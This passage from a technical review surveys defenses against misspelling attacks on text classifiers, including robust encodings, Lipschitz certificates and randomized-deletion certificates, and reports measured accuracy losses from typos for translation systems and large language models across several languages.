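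Some misspellings have more than one plausible correction. "Whitch", for instance, could be "which" or "witch". On 322 sentences with such an ambiguous error, the plain semi-character network corrected 65.9%, the BERT corrector 72.1% and the commercial service Grammarly 71.4%. Jezabek and Singh object that a separate corrector must output a single word, which hides the ambiguity from the classifier. They instead trained a small network to turn letters directly into vectors like those that BERT normally gets from its tokenizer, without retraining BERT itself. Under their ten-word attack, this raised accuracy on the short reviews from 42.2% to 57.0%, but accuracy on clean text fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. On the longer IMDb reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 60.6% to 70.6%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

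False corrections remain a problem in recent work. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that repairs text before it reaches an open-weight language model. The program looks for damaged words and replaces each one with the most common word within two letter edits. It restored 67.0% of the damaged words, but its detector had a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. False repairs matter most in ordinary writing, where nearly every word is already spelled correctly.

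## Proofs that cover every permitted typo

A defense may survive an attack only because the attack was weak. Pruthi and colleagues' word recognizer, for example, did much worse against stronger searches than against the original one. The same has often happened to defenses for other kinds of input. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that researchers defeated six of nine defenses accepted for ICLR 2018 months before the conference, and got around another thirteen soon afterward. A certificate, by contrast, rules out every attack that uses only the edits it covers, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

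Trying every edit is rarely possible. Jones and colleagues allow one typo in every word. Under that rule, the phrase "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions, and the average film review has about 10<sup>97</sup>. Their method turns most of these versions into the same input, which leaves few enough inputs to check. Later certificates instead limit how much each edit can change the classifier's output.

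### One encoding for words that share typos

In Jones and colleagues' main tests, the attacker may insert, delete or substitute one letter in each word, or swap two neighboring letters, but may not change the first or last letter. Their method, robust encodings, works as follows:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent English words and link any two that a permitted edit could turn into the same string.
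2. Divide the words into groups, using the links as a guide.
3. Replace every word with the most frequent member of its group, which serves as the group's encoding.
4. Give a string outside the vocabulary the encoding of the most frequent word that could have produced it. If no word could have, replace it with a mask symbol.
5. Train an ordinary classifier, such as BERT, on the encoded text.
6. To check a text, list the encodings an attacker could reach from each word, and run the classifier on every combination.

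The last step is practical because the method encodes each word separately and most words have only one reachable encoding. A word recognizer also uses the neighboring words, so a typo in one word can change the recognizer's guess about another, which makes the reachable encodings much harder to list.

Choosing how to group the words is difficult. For example, inserting a letter in "at" and deleting one from "abet" can both give "aet", while "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". No string is one permitted edit away from both "at" and "about". Putting all three words in one group makes every typo harmless, but the classifier can no longer tell "at" from "about". If each word has its own group, the classifier can distinguish them, but an attacker can turn "abet" into any of the three encodings.

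Jones and colleagues balance the two aims with a score. In the version below, lower is better:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|+\gamma\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w-\mu_{c(w)}\rVert^2$$

Here ρ(*w*) is the frequency of word *w*, and |*B*(*w*)| is the number of encodings an attacker can reach from it. The vector *v<sub>w</sub>* has a 1 in that word's position and 0 elsewhere, and *μ*<sub>*c*(*w*)</sub> is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's group. The second sum therefore grows when frequent words share a group. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gave the best worst-case accuracy on a separate set of film reviews.

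Suppose "at" accounts for 60% of the occurrences of the three words, "about" for 39% and "abet" for 1%.

| Grouping | Average reachable encodings | Distinctions lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1.00 | 0.488 | 0.846 |
| "about" with "abet", "at" alone | 1.01 | 0.020 | 0.713 |
| All separate | 1.02 | 0 | 0.714 |

The middle grouping is slightly better than the others. Its drawback is that the classifier always receives "about" in place of the rare word "abet", even in clean text. An attacker can still change "abet" to "aet", which the program encodes as "at", so the classifier must give the right answer for both the "about" and "at" versions of the sentence. A sentence with three such words has eight versions to check.

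### What the encodings gain and cost

Jones and colleagues tested the encodings on six English tasks. One was to label film reviews, and the others were to decide whether two texts meant the same thing, whether one followed from the other, or whether a sentence answered a question. The table gives average accuracy. The attack searched only a few typos per word.

| Defense for BERT | Clean | Under attack | Exact worst case |
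|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| Training on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Word recognizer with neutral word | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| Encodings, all linked words together | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Encodings, balanced groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The balanced encodings kept 71.3% accuracy against every permitted combination of typos, twice the recognizer's accuracy against a limited search for harmful ones. On the encodings, that search overstated worst-case accuracy by 2.1 points.

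On clean text, the encodings lowered BERT's accuracy by 10 points. The drop was largest, at 15.5 points, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On another such test, accuracy was only 59.2% on clean text and 49.8% in the worst case, which is about the same as guessing. On film reviews, worst-case accuracy was 80.7% with a typo allowed in every word, better than the recognizer's 75.0% with a single edit in the whole review.

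Scrambled words are easier to handle. If the attacker may only reorder a word's inner letters, the first letter, the last letter and the sorted inner letters never change, so an encoding built from them is the same for every scramble. With this encoding, average accuracy was 81.4% both on clean text and in the worst case, while a search for damaging scrambles lowered unprotected BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

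### Errors outside the permitted set

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier that used these encodings. Under similar limits, they succeeded on only 0.96% of the film reviews it had labeled correctly. The success rate rose to 71.7% when they could change last letters, 88.9% when they could change first letters instead, 98.1% when they could use characters other than lowercase English letters, and 100% with no limits. These higher rates don't contradict the proof, because it doesn't cover the additional edits.

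The permitted set covers only some natural errors. "Recieve" is a permitted swap, and a word missing one inner letter is a permitted deletion. "Fone" for "phone" is excluded because it changes the first letter and takes two edits, and "they" for "then" because it changes the last letter. Many phonetic spellings and wrong verb endings fall outside the set for the same reasons.

When ordinary errors are among the permitted typos, accuracy cannot fall below the worst-case figure, but this guarantee may be of little use to someone who makes few mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' test, plain BERT still labeled 86.1% of film reviews correctly with a typo in one random word. With balanced encodings, BERT labeled 83.1% of clean reviews correctly.

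### Limiting the effect of each edit

Newer certificates use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. These edits can involve any character in any position, including first letters, spaces and punctuation. But the limit on edits applies to the whole text rather than to each word, and swapping two neighboring letters counts as two edits.

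Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify a classifier by calculating a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much its output can change for each unit of change in its input. Let *g*(*S*) be the classifier's margin on text *S*, meaning the score of its chosen label minus the score of another label. If *G* is the constant and *d* the edit distance, then

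$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\,d(S,S')$$

and no attack with up to ⌊*g*(*S*)/*G*⌋ edits can put the other label ahead. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With a margin of 2.4 and a constant of 1, the label is safe against two edits.

To find *G*, they calculate how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference in its input, then multiply the results. One network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.2% on film reviews, but its *G* was about 129, too large for the method to certify any of its answers. They therefore divide each layer by its maximum magnification during training, which keeps *G* at or below 1. This lowered accuracy to 66.6%, not far above the 55.7% that a classifier would get by always giving the same label.

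The tested networks read characters and had a single convolutional layer. For each kind of text, the table shows the version with the most answers certified against one edit. "Exact" is the accuracy measured by trying every possible edit.

| Texts | Clean | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
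| Long film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On short film reviews, the method certified fewer than half of the answers that withstood every permitted edit. Its advantage is speed. For fake news, trying every edit took an average of 979 seconds per text, while the certificate took 0.014 seconds and needed only one run of the network.

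The method doesn't yet work for transformers. A tokenizer regroups letters before they reach the network, and nobody has found a suitable limit on how much one edit can change the result. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Voting on randomly shortened texts

RS-Del, Huang and colleagues' method, can certify any classifier because it needs only the classifier's answers. It makes many copies of the input and deletes each element of each copy with probability *p*. The classifier labels every copy, and RS-Del returns the most common label.

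Suppose an attacker has replaced *r* elements. With probability *p<sup>r</sup>*, the program happens to delete all of them, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The winning label's share of the vote, *μ*, can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p<sup>r</sup>*. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for insertions and deletions. With two labels, the winner is safe as long as its share stays above one half, so the number of edits the certificate covers is

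$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

If the program deletes 90% of the elements and the winner gets 95% of the vote, its share is at least 54% after five edits but could be as low as 48% after six. Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits at this deletion rate, so certifying more requires deleting a larger share of the elements.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that labels computer programs as harmful or harmless. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median certificate covered 137 edited bytes. The guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, not with certainty, because the method estimates the vote from a sample of about a thousand copies.

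In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) applied this to text with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They deleted 80% to 95% of the words and counted edits in whole words, so any respelling of a word is one edit. This certificate therefore does cover "fone", and even misspellings with several wrong letters. The last column below estimates how many words would be misspelled in an average text at the 2.74% rate Flor and colleagues found in exam essays.

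| Texts | Average words | Clean, plain RoBERTa | Clean, with deletion | Median word edits certified | Expected misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Long film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6.3 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 7.4 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 10.5 |

In four of the five collections, an average text by writers like these would have more misspelled words than the median certificate covers. The proof wouldn't apply to such a text, though the classifier might still label it correctly, since these errors aren't chosen to cause harm.

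Because the certificate counts whole words, it also covers edits that change a sentence's meaning. "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a classifier certified against one word edit must give both the same label, even if the task is to tell them apart. This may be why accuracy fell most on film reviews, where a single "not" can matter.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete more words from longer texts, which usually repeat more of their content. This increased the average number of certified edits by over 50% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2 points compared with earlier certified methods. They acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning.

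### The gap to large language models

These worst-case certificates cover a single label, usually one predicted by a model much smaller than current ones. A translation or a chatbot's answer can change in many harmless ways, so a proof would first need a definition of which changes count as failures. Even for classification, the voting method in *CERT-ED* runs the model 5,000 times per text, and the model has to classify text with most of its words removed.

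*CluCERT* (2025) certifies language-model classifiers against a limited number of replaced words. It doesn't cover insertions or deletions, so a misplaced space that splits a word in two would fall outside the guarantee. Counting the model's tokens instead of words wouldn't solve this, because one typo can change several tokens. Tao and colleagues tested three language-model tokenizers at a noise rate of 10% and found that character edits changed the token sequence six to seven times as much as word edits did.

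*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation by replacing most of the voting with a faster check, calibrated on sample inputs. On photographs, ordinary voting certified 70.1% of inputs and needed 2,000 runs of the model for each. The check approved 56.1% and needed 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. However, it gives a weaker guarantee, which is that an attacker can change the answer and still pass the check at most 5% of the time, averaged over future inputs. The average guarantees nothing about a particular message, so the 5% limit may not hold for a spammer who writes many messages and sends only those that pass.

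In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) certify three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against random changes to the prompt, including keyboard typos. Their certificate bounds how far such changes are likely to move the scores the model gives to possible answers. They found that random changes often push these scores in a consistent direction, and that subtracting the average shift can make the model more robust without retraining all of it. These guarantees cover only average-case robustness.

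## How large language models handle typos

The translation systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested in 2017 lost more than half their BLEU scores on heavily misspelled text. Developers have since moved to much larger models that learn from far more text, often in many languages. Peters and Martins found these models far more robust to misspellings than their predecessors. However, several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that large language models are still less accurate on misspelled text than on clean text.

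### Quality lost per misspelled word

Peters and Martins took sentences from FLORES-200, a multilingual translation test set, and put errors into 10% to 100% of the words. Each test used one kind of error: two neighboring characters swapped, a character missing, a character doubled, or a character replaced by one from a neighboring key. They scored the translations with COMET and gave it the clean source sentences, so the misspellings could affect the score only through the translation.

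The study compared four kinds of model. The OPUS models are small, with 74 to 235 million parameters, and each was trained from scratch on a single language pair. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model built on Meta's Llama 2 and tuned for translation. The fourth is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose size and training data are unknown. The developers of the three open kinds didn't use any technique meant to make them robust to noise.

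To summarize each model's decline in one number, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line to its scores, starting from the clean score. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of misspelled words at noise level *i*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the change in COMET from the clean score, the slope of the best-fitting line is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,d_i}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The COMET-slope estimates how much a model's COMET score would change if every word contained an error, so a slope near zero means the model is robust. The table gives the slopes for English to French.

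| | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 87.7 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Slope, swap | −71.0 | −21.8 | −18.7 | −4.5 |
| Slope, missing character | −64.3 | −21.6 | −18.6 | −7.3 |
| Slope, doubled character | −47.4 | −3.6 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| Slope, neighboring key | −73.4 | −25.1 | −27.1 | −8.2 |

The four models were almost equally good on clean text, but swaps did about 16 times as much damage to OPUS as to GPT-3.5. OPUS also declined most steeply for every kind of error in the other seven translation directions.

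The slope describes heavy noise better than light noise because, with ten evenly spaced noise levels, the three highest carry 64% of the weight in the formula and the three lowest less than 4%. If the decline is a straight line, swaps in 2.74% of words, the error rate of Flor and colleagues' exam writers, would lower OPUS's COMET score by 1.9 points and GPT-3.5's by only 0.1. All four kinds of model are now several generations old, so these figures show an improvement that had already happened by 2024.

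### Why the newer models coped better

Neither size nor training on many languages is enough to explain why some models handle typos better than others. Peters and Martins also tested M2M, an earlier multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, and a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion. The smaller NLLB lost about as little translation quality as the full one, while M2M lost almost as much as OPUS.

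Differences between tokenizers don't fully explain the gain either. Keyboard typos raised the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore also received badly fragmented words, but it usually translated them correctly. In Korean, Tower's tokenizer splits even clean words into very small pieces, so clean and misspelled sentences share more tokens than they do with NLLB's tokenizer. Tower still lost slightly more than NLLB when translating Korean with swaps (slopes of −26.2 and −22.9, respectively).

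The amount and variety of training text may matter more, since web text contains many misspellings. In Pagnoni and colleagues' tests, a Llama model trained on 16 times as much data as a similarly designed model did much better on noisy text. Peters and Martins reach no conclusion about the cause.

They also found that NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent text as the number of errors rose, even where the translation got worse. Someone who can't read the source language may therefore have little warning that a translation is wrong.

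### Social media and spelling correction

The newer models also did better on MTNT, the collection of Reddit comments. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.5 COMET, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. Further training on MTNT's sentence pairs raised OPUS to 79.4 and NLLB to 80.9, both still below GPT-3.5's score without such training.

To measure the effect of nonstandard spelling, Peters and Martins translated the original and corrected versions of the posts in MultiLexNorm, mostly tweets. They used a reference-free relative of COMET to score both translations against the corrected source, then measured the difference:

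$$\Delta QE = QE(x_c,y_c)-QE(x_c,y_n)$$

Here *x<sub>c</sub>* is the corrected source, *y<sub>c</sub>* its translation and *y<sub>n</sub>* the translation of the original tweet. From English to German, the original spelling lowered scores by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. To correct the tweets, annotators had changed 7% to 9% of the words, depending on the language.

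On real tweets, OPUS lost about 6 times as much as GPT-3.5, compared with 19 times as much when Peters and Martins swapped characters in sentences for the same translation direction. The newer models' advantage was smaller on tweets, perhaps because tweets also contain slang and abbreviations that a model can't work out from the letters.

Peters and Martins then tried correcting the English source before translation. They used JamSpell, a fast spell checker that considers short sequences of words, and a large mT5 model that they trained on misspellings from the NeuSpell project. When at least half the words contained errors, the mT5 corrector raised OPUS's English–French score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5's score fell slightly. On clean text, correction lowered scores by at most 0.5 points with JamSpell and 0.1 with mT5.

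On MTNT, however, both correctors lowered every model's score by at least 1 point. With Tower as the translator, the mT5 corrector improved 29% of the translations and made 35% worse. Always picking the best of the three translations (one without correction and one with each corrector) would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 81.3 to 82.2. Correcting only the inputs that benefit could therefore still help a robust model, but the potential gain is small.

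### Losses with one word in ten misspelled

Four later studies tested language models on questions, classification and other tasks at roughly comparable error rates. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing mistakes in twelve languages. It picks words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so it picks a nine-letter word 1.5 times as often as a four-letter one. It then replaces a letter with a neighboring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. It does not change numbers. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families.

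In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on English arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. Their test suite, HIVE, contains six kinds of keyboard error and changes that imitate dictated speech. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on French text with keyboard typos, missing accents or missing apostrophes.

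In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) used real errors from Wikipedia's edit history for two of their three tasks. For the third, recognizing names, they simulated keyboard errors because the edit history contained few misspelled names. They trained nine older models on the tasks before testing them.

The table compares the average losses. The points for Zhao and colleagues are calculated from the scores and percentage losses they report for the instruction-tuned models.

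| Test | Parameters | Words misspelled | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, twelve languages | 1 to 13 billion | 10% | 1.7 to 4.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, French keyboard typos | 4 to 32 billion | 10% | 0.9 to 4.0 |
| Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, six languages | 0.2 to 13 billion | 8% to 15% | 2.3 to 4.3 |
| Hu and colleagues, English keyboard errors | 7 to 14 billion | up to about 12% | almost none |

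Three of the four studies found average losses of about 1 to 4 points, even though they tested different languages and tasks. Hu and colleagues' result is less of an exception than it looks, because they measured the effect of different error rates on only two models and three English tests, and English was also one of the most robust languages in Zhao and colleagues' study. Small losses are also hard to detect. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong solely because of variation in the computation.

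Accuracy in HIVE stayed flat until about 12% of words contained errors, then fell steeply. With an error in every word, models lost 30 to 40 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Concentrated errors did the most harm. Three edits in each of 20% of the words were about twice as damaging as one edit in each of 50%, presumably because a model can use context to recover a word with a single typo but not one that is mostly wrong. The exam writers' error rate is well below the 12% threshold, and the 11% estimated for hurried typing on phones is just below it.

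Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos do more harm in reasoning tasks than in classification. Qwen's accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual set of arithmetic problems, fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% when 70% of the words were misspelled. Its accuracy on XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, hardly changed at a 10% typo rate. The difference partly reflects how the tasks are scored. A model that guesses on XNLI still gets a third of the answers right, so its accuracy has less room to fall than on arithmetic, where guessing almost never works.

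HIVE only partly supports this conclusion. Neighboring-key errors lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on GSM8K, but also by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on programming tasks, where the models could still read intact examples of what the program should do. A typo may therefore matter less if the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt.

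### Which typos do the most harm

Both MulTypo and HIVE suggest that realistic keyboard slips do less harm than arbitrary changes. With the number of edits held constant, Hu and colleagues found that replacing letters with neighboring keys lowered scores by an average of 3.07 points, compared with 3.61 for random letters, a small but statistically significant difference. They suggest that neighboring letters on an English keyboard rarely occur together in words, so a slip is less likely to produce a plausible piece of another word.

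Zhao and colleagues tested one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on three kinds of error: arbitrary edits not based on keyboard layout, keyboard typos from MulTypo, and errors from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' Wikipedia collection. The table gives the scores averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task | Arbitrary, 10% | Wikipedia, 10% | Keyboard, 10% | Arbitrary, 70% | Wikipedia, 70% | Keyboard, 70% |
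|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (XNLI) | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Knowledge questions | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| Arithmetic (MGSM) | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

Keyboard typos did the least damage in every task when 70% of the words were misspelled, but at 10% they were not clearly less harmful in sentence inference or translation. If the arbitrary edits also changed numbers, which MulTypo never does, they would have made some arithmetic problems impossible to solve, which may partly explain the very large gap in that task.

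Zhao and colleagues suggest that models tolerate realistic typos because their training data contained similar ones. The Wikipedia errors don't fit this explanation well, because people made them, yet at 70% they did more damage than arbitrary edits in four of the five tasks. One reason may be that the collection also includes pairs of correctly spelled words, one letter apart, that editors exchanged, such as German "hören" ("to hear") and "hörten" ("heard"). Using the wrong word can change what a sentence means.

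To find a more general cause, Hu and colleagues compared the tokens of each clean question with those of its altered version. Across 18 kinds of change, including the imitations of speech, the share of original tokens that survived had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, compared with only −0.28 for the share of new tokens. They conclude that destroying the original tokens harms accuracy much more than adding new ones beside them, which has little effect.

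Whether a typo keeps all of a word's original letters also matters. When edits changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, but swapping or doubling them, which keeps every original letter, lowered it by only 2.4. GPT-3.5's translation slopes follow the same order, with smaller losses from doubled or swapped letters than from missing or wrong ones. NLLB, however, lost about as much from swaps as from missing letters. Perhaps only GPT-3.5, the stronger model, could use letters that were present but out of order.

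### Differences between languages

Zhao and colleagues found that average losses at a 10% typo rate varied widely by language. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the clean score, with a minus sign where the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
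| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |

Losses were generally smaller in English, German and French than in Hindi and Bengali, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the amount of training text and to the Latin alphabet. Greek and Russian don't fit this explanation neatly, since Gemma lost nothing in Greek, and Russian was among the most fragile languages for two model families but not for Qwen. Some of the variation may come from the mix of tasks, which also differs by language. In translation, Gemma was more robust to misspellings in English source text than in other languages.

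Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found the opposite pattern on XNLI, where Wikipedia errors did the most harm in English. Multilingual BERT lost 10.6 points in English and 5.7 in German. They attribute this to the number and types of words replaced. The errors covered 14% of the English words and 13% of the German ones, so the number can't explain much, and the types of words probably mattered more.

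Some writing systems allow errors that English doesn't. Korean writers type individual letters, called jamo, which the computer assembles into syllable blocks. The block 감 ("gam") contains three. Leaving out the last gives 가 ("ga"), another valid syllable, while typing them in the wrong order can leave loose letters that form no syllable. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) put such errors into 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean examinations. They altered 5% to 25% of the syllables, except in the missing-space test, where they removed 5% to 25% of the spaces.

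They also sorted a large collection of real Korean errors into the same categories. The table shows how common each type was among keyboard errors and the average loss for two models, EXAONE (from the Korean company LG) and Qwen3. Some errors belong to more than one category.

| Error | Share of real keyboard errors | EXAONE, 7.8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 43.5% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
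| Wrong letter | 39.5% | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Missing final consonant | 19.6% | 3.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Repeated letter | 12.9% | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Letters in the wrong order | 3.9% | 5.8 points | 4.1 points |

The most common type of error did almost no harm, and the rarest hurt EXAONE's performance most. A test that weights all types equally can therefore misjudge the loss an ordinary Korean user would see. Translation from Korean was also GPT-3.5's weak point in Peters and Martins' experiments, where its slope for swaps was −20.9, compared with −4 to −7 in the other seven directions.

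Japanese writers usually type the sounds of a word in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. One typing error can therefore change a whole word. "Sanka" becomes the word for "participation", but "sanak" becomes a meaningless string of two characters and a stray k. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated such errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They applied each type of error to 10% of the characters or words it could affect.

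Swapping letters before conversion lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 56.2%, and using a wrong letter lowered it to 54.2%. Choosing the wrong word with the same pronunciation lowered it only to 60.5%. In one question, the word for "currently" became "original sin", but the models could still find the answer from the rest of the sentence. The drop may also have been small because the program could replace only words on a prepared list, which limited the number of errors.

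### Larger and newer models

Larger models are usually more accurate on misspelled text, but mainly because they are more accurate in general. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at a 10% typo rate, the smallest and largest Gemma models lost about the same number of points from their average scores, 2.4 and 2.3. That was 9.9% of the smallest model's clean score but 3.7% of the largest's, which was more than twice as high. The middle-sized Qwen lost more than the small one by either measure. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised clean scores without making models more robust. Putting more worked examples in the prompt didn't help either.

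Model size helped more clearly in the French tests. Averaged over all three kinds of variation at the higher error rate, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and by 0.7 points for the one with 32 billion. But the probabilities that larger models gave their answers didn't always remain more reliable. For one Qwen model, answers given a probability of 40% to 50% were right 51% of the time on clean text and only 34% of the time at the higher error rate. In most cases where an answer changed from right to wrong, the model had given its top two choices similar probabilities.

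Yu and colleagues also ran the French text through a spell checker, LanguageTool, and accepted only corrections that fitted their rules for accents, apostrophes and keyboard slips. At the higher error rate, this raised every model's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and the smallest Qwen model recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost. Restricting the corrections may have helped avoid the kind of damage that the correctors did to Reddit comments.

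A model's design may matter as well as its size. *Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) reports that BERT-like models were better than language models at finding events in clean Bangla news text, but their performance fell considerably more on noisy text. Training on both clean text and speech transcripts narrowed the gap. In an earlier study of name recognition, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that two older language models, BLOOM and Falcon, tended to lose more performance than BERT-like ones. The results may differ because the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models in the Bangla study are newer and better, or because the two tasks are not comparable.

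Most of these models are small by 2026 standards, and Hu and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate losses for the strongest assistants. Lee and Lee also ran their Korean questions on two larger models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 2026 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Typos lowered the accuracy of both, and errors inside syllables again did more harm than missing spaces. The Flash-Lite result shows that typos still reduced accuracy in a 2026 commercial product, but Flash-Lite is a low-cost model, so the result doesn't show how much they affect the most capable models.

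### Reasoning before answering

Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out what a misspelled word should be. Hu and colleagues tested this on 164 arithmetic problems with Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without a "thinking" stage. Neighboring-key errors lowered the model's score by 6.8 points without thinking and by 1.8 points with it. Random letters lowered the score by 7.3 points without thinking and not at all with it.

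This is a large improvement, but it rests on few problems. Each is worth 0.6 points, and for neighboring keys the net loss fell from 11 problems to 3. Thinking helped less when a rewrite imitated casual speech, reducing the loss only from 6.4 points to 5.5. When a program had compressed the spoken question, the loss grew with thinking, from 27.0 points to 33.5, perhaps because some of the rewrites had dropped facts that reasoning could not restore.

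Lee and Lee found less benefit from step-by-step reasoning in Korean. They asked four models either to answer directly or to reason first. Reasoning raised accuracy on both misspelled and clean questions, so the gap between them mostly remained. The table gives that gap for wrong-letter errors on the examination questions and on a Korean mathematics test.

| Model | Exams, direct | Exams, reasoning | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, reasoning |
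|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE, 2.4 billion | 2.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| EXAONE, 7.8 billion | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 3.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

In six of the eight comparisons, the gap was wider with reasoning. The models in the two studies differ in size and training. Lee and Lee also compared step-by-step prompts with direct answers, while Hu and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode that Qwen3 was trained to use. The Korean examinations test specialist knowledge as well, so a damaged technical term may be harder to recover than an ordinary word in an arithmetic problem.

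The Japanese results also suggest that reasoning isn't a complete remedy. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 70.8% to 61.5% with wrong letters, a bigger drop than the average for all eleven models. But chance may account for several points, because the test was small and a further-trained version of the same model scored 3.7 points higher when only the width of numbers and Latin letters changed. Mibayashi and Ohshima also limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens, which could have cut off some answers if garbled questions took longer to work out.

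Reasoning helps models answer questions that contain typos, though the typos still lower accuracy. With reasoning, A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model, answered 52.5% of the examination questions correctly when the text had wrong letters, compared with 49.5% when it answered clean questions directly. Warning the models that a question might contain typos did not reliably improve accuracy, and a Korean grammar corrector lowered accuracy on wrong-letter errors for all four models.

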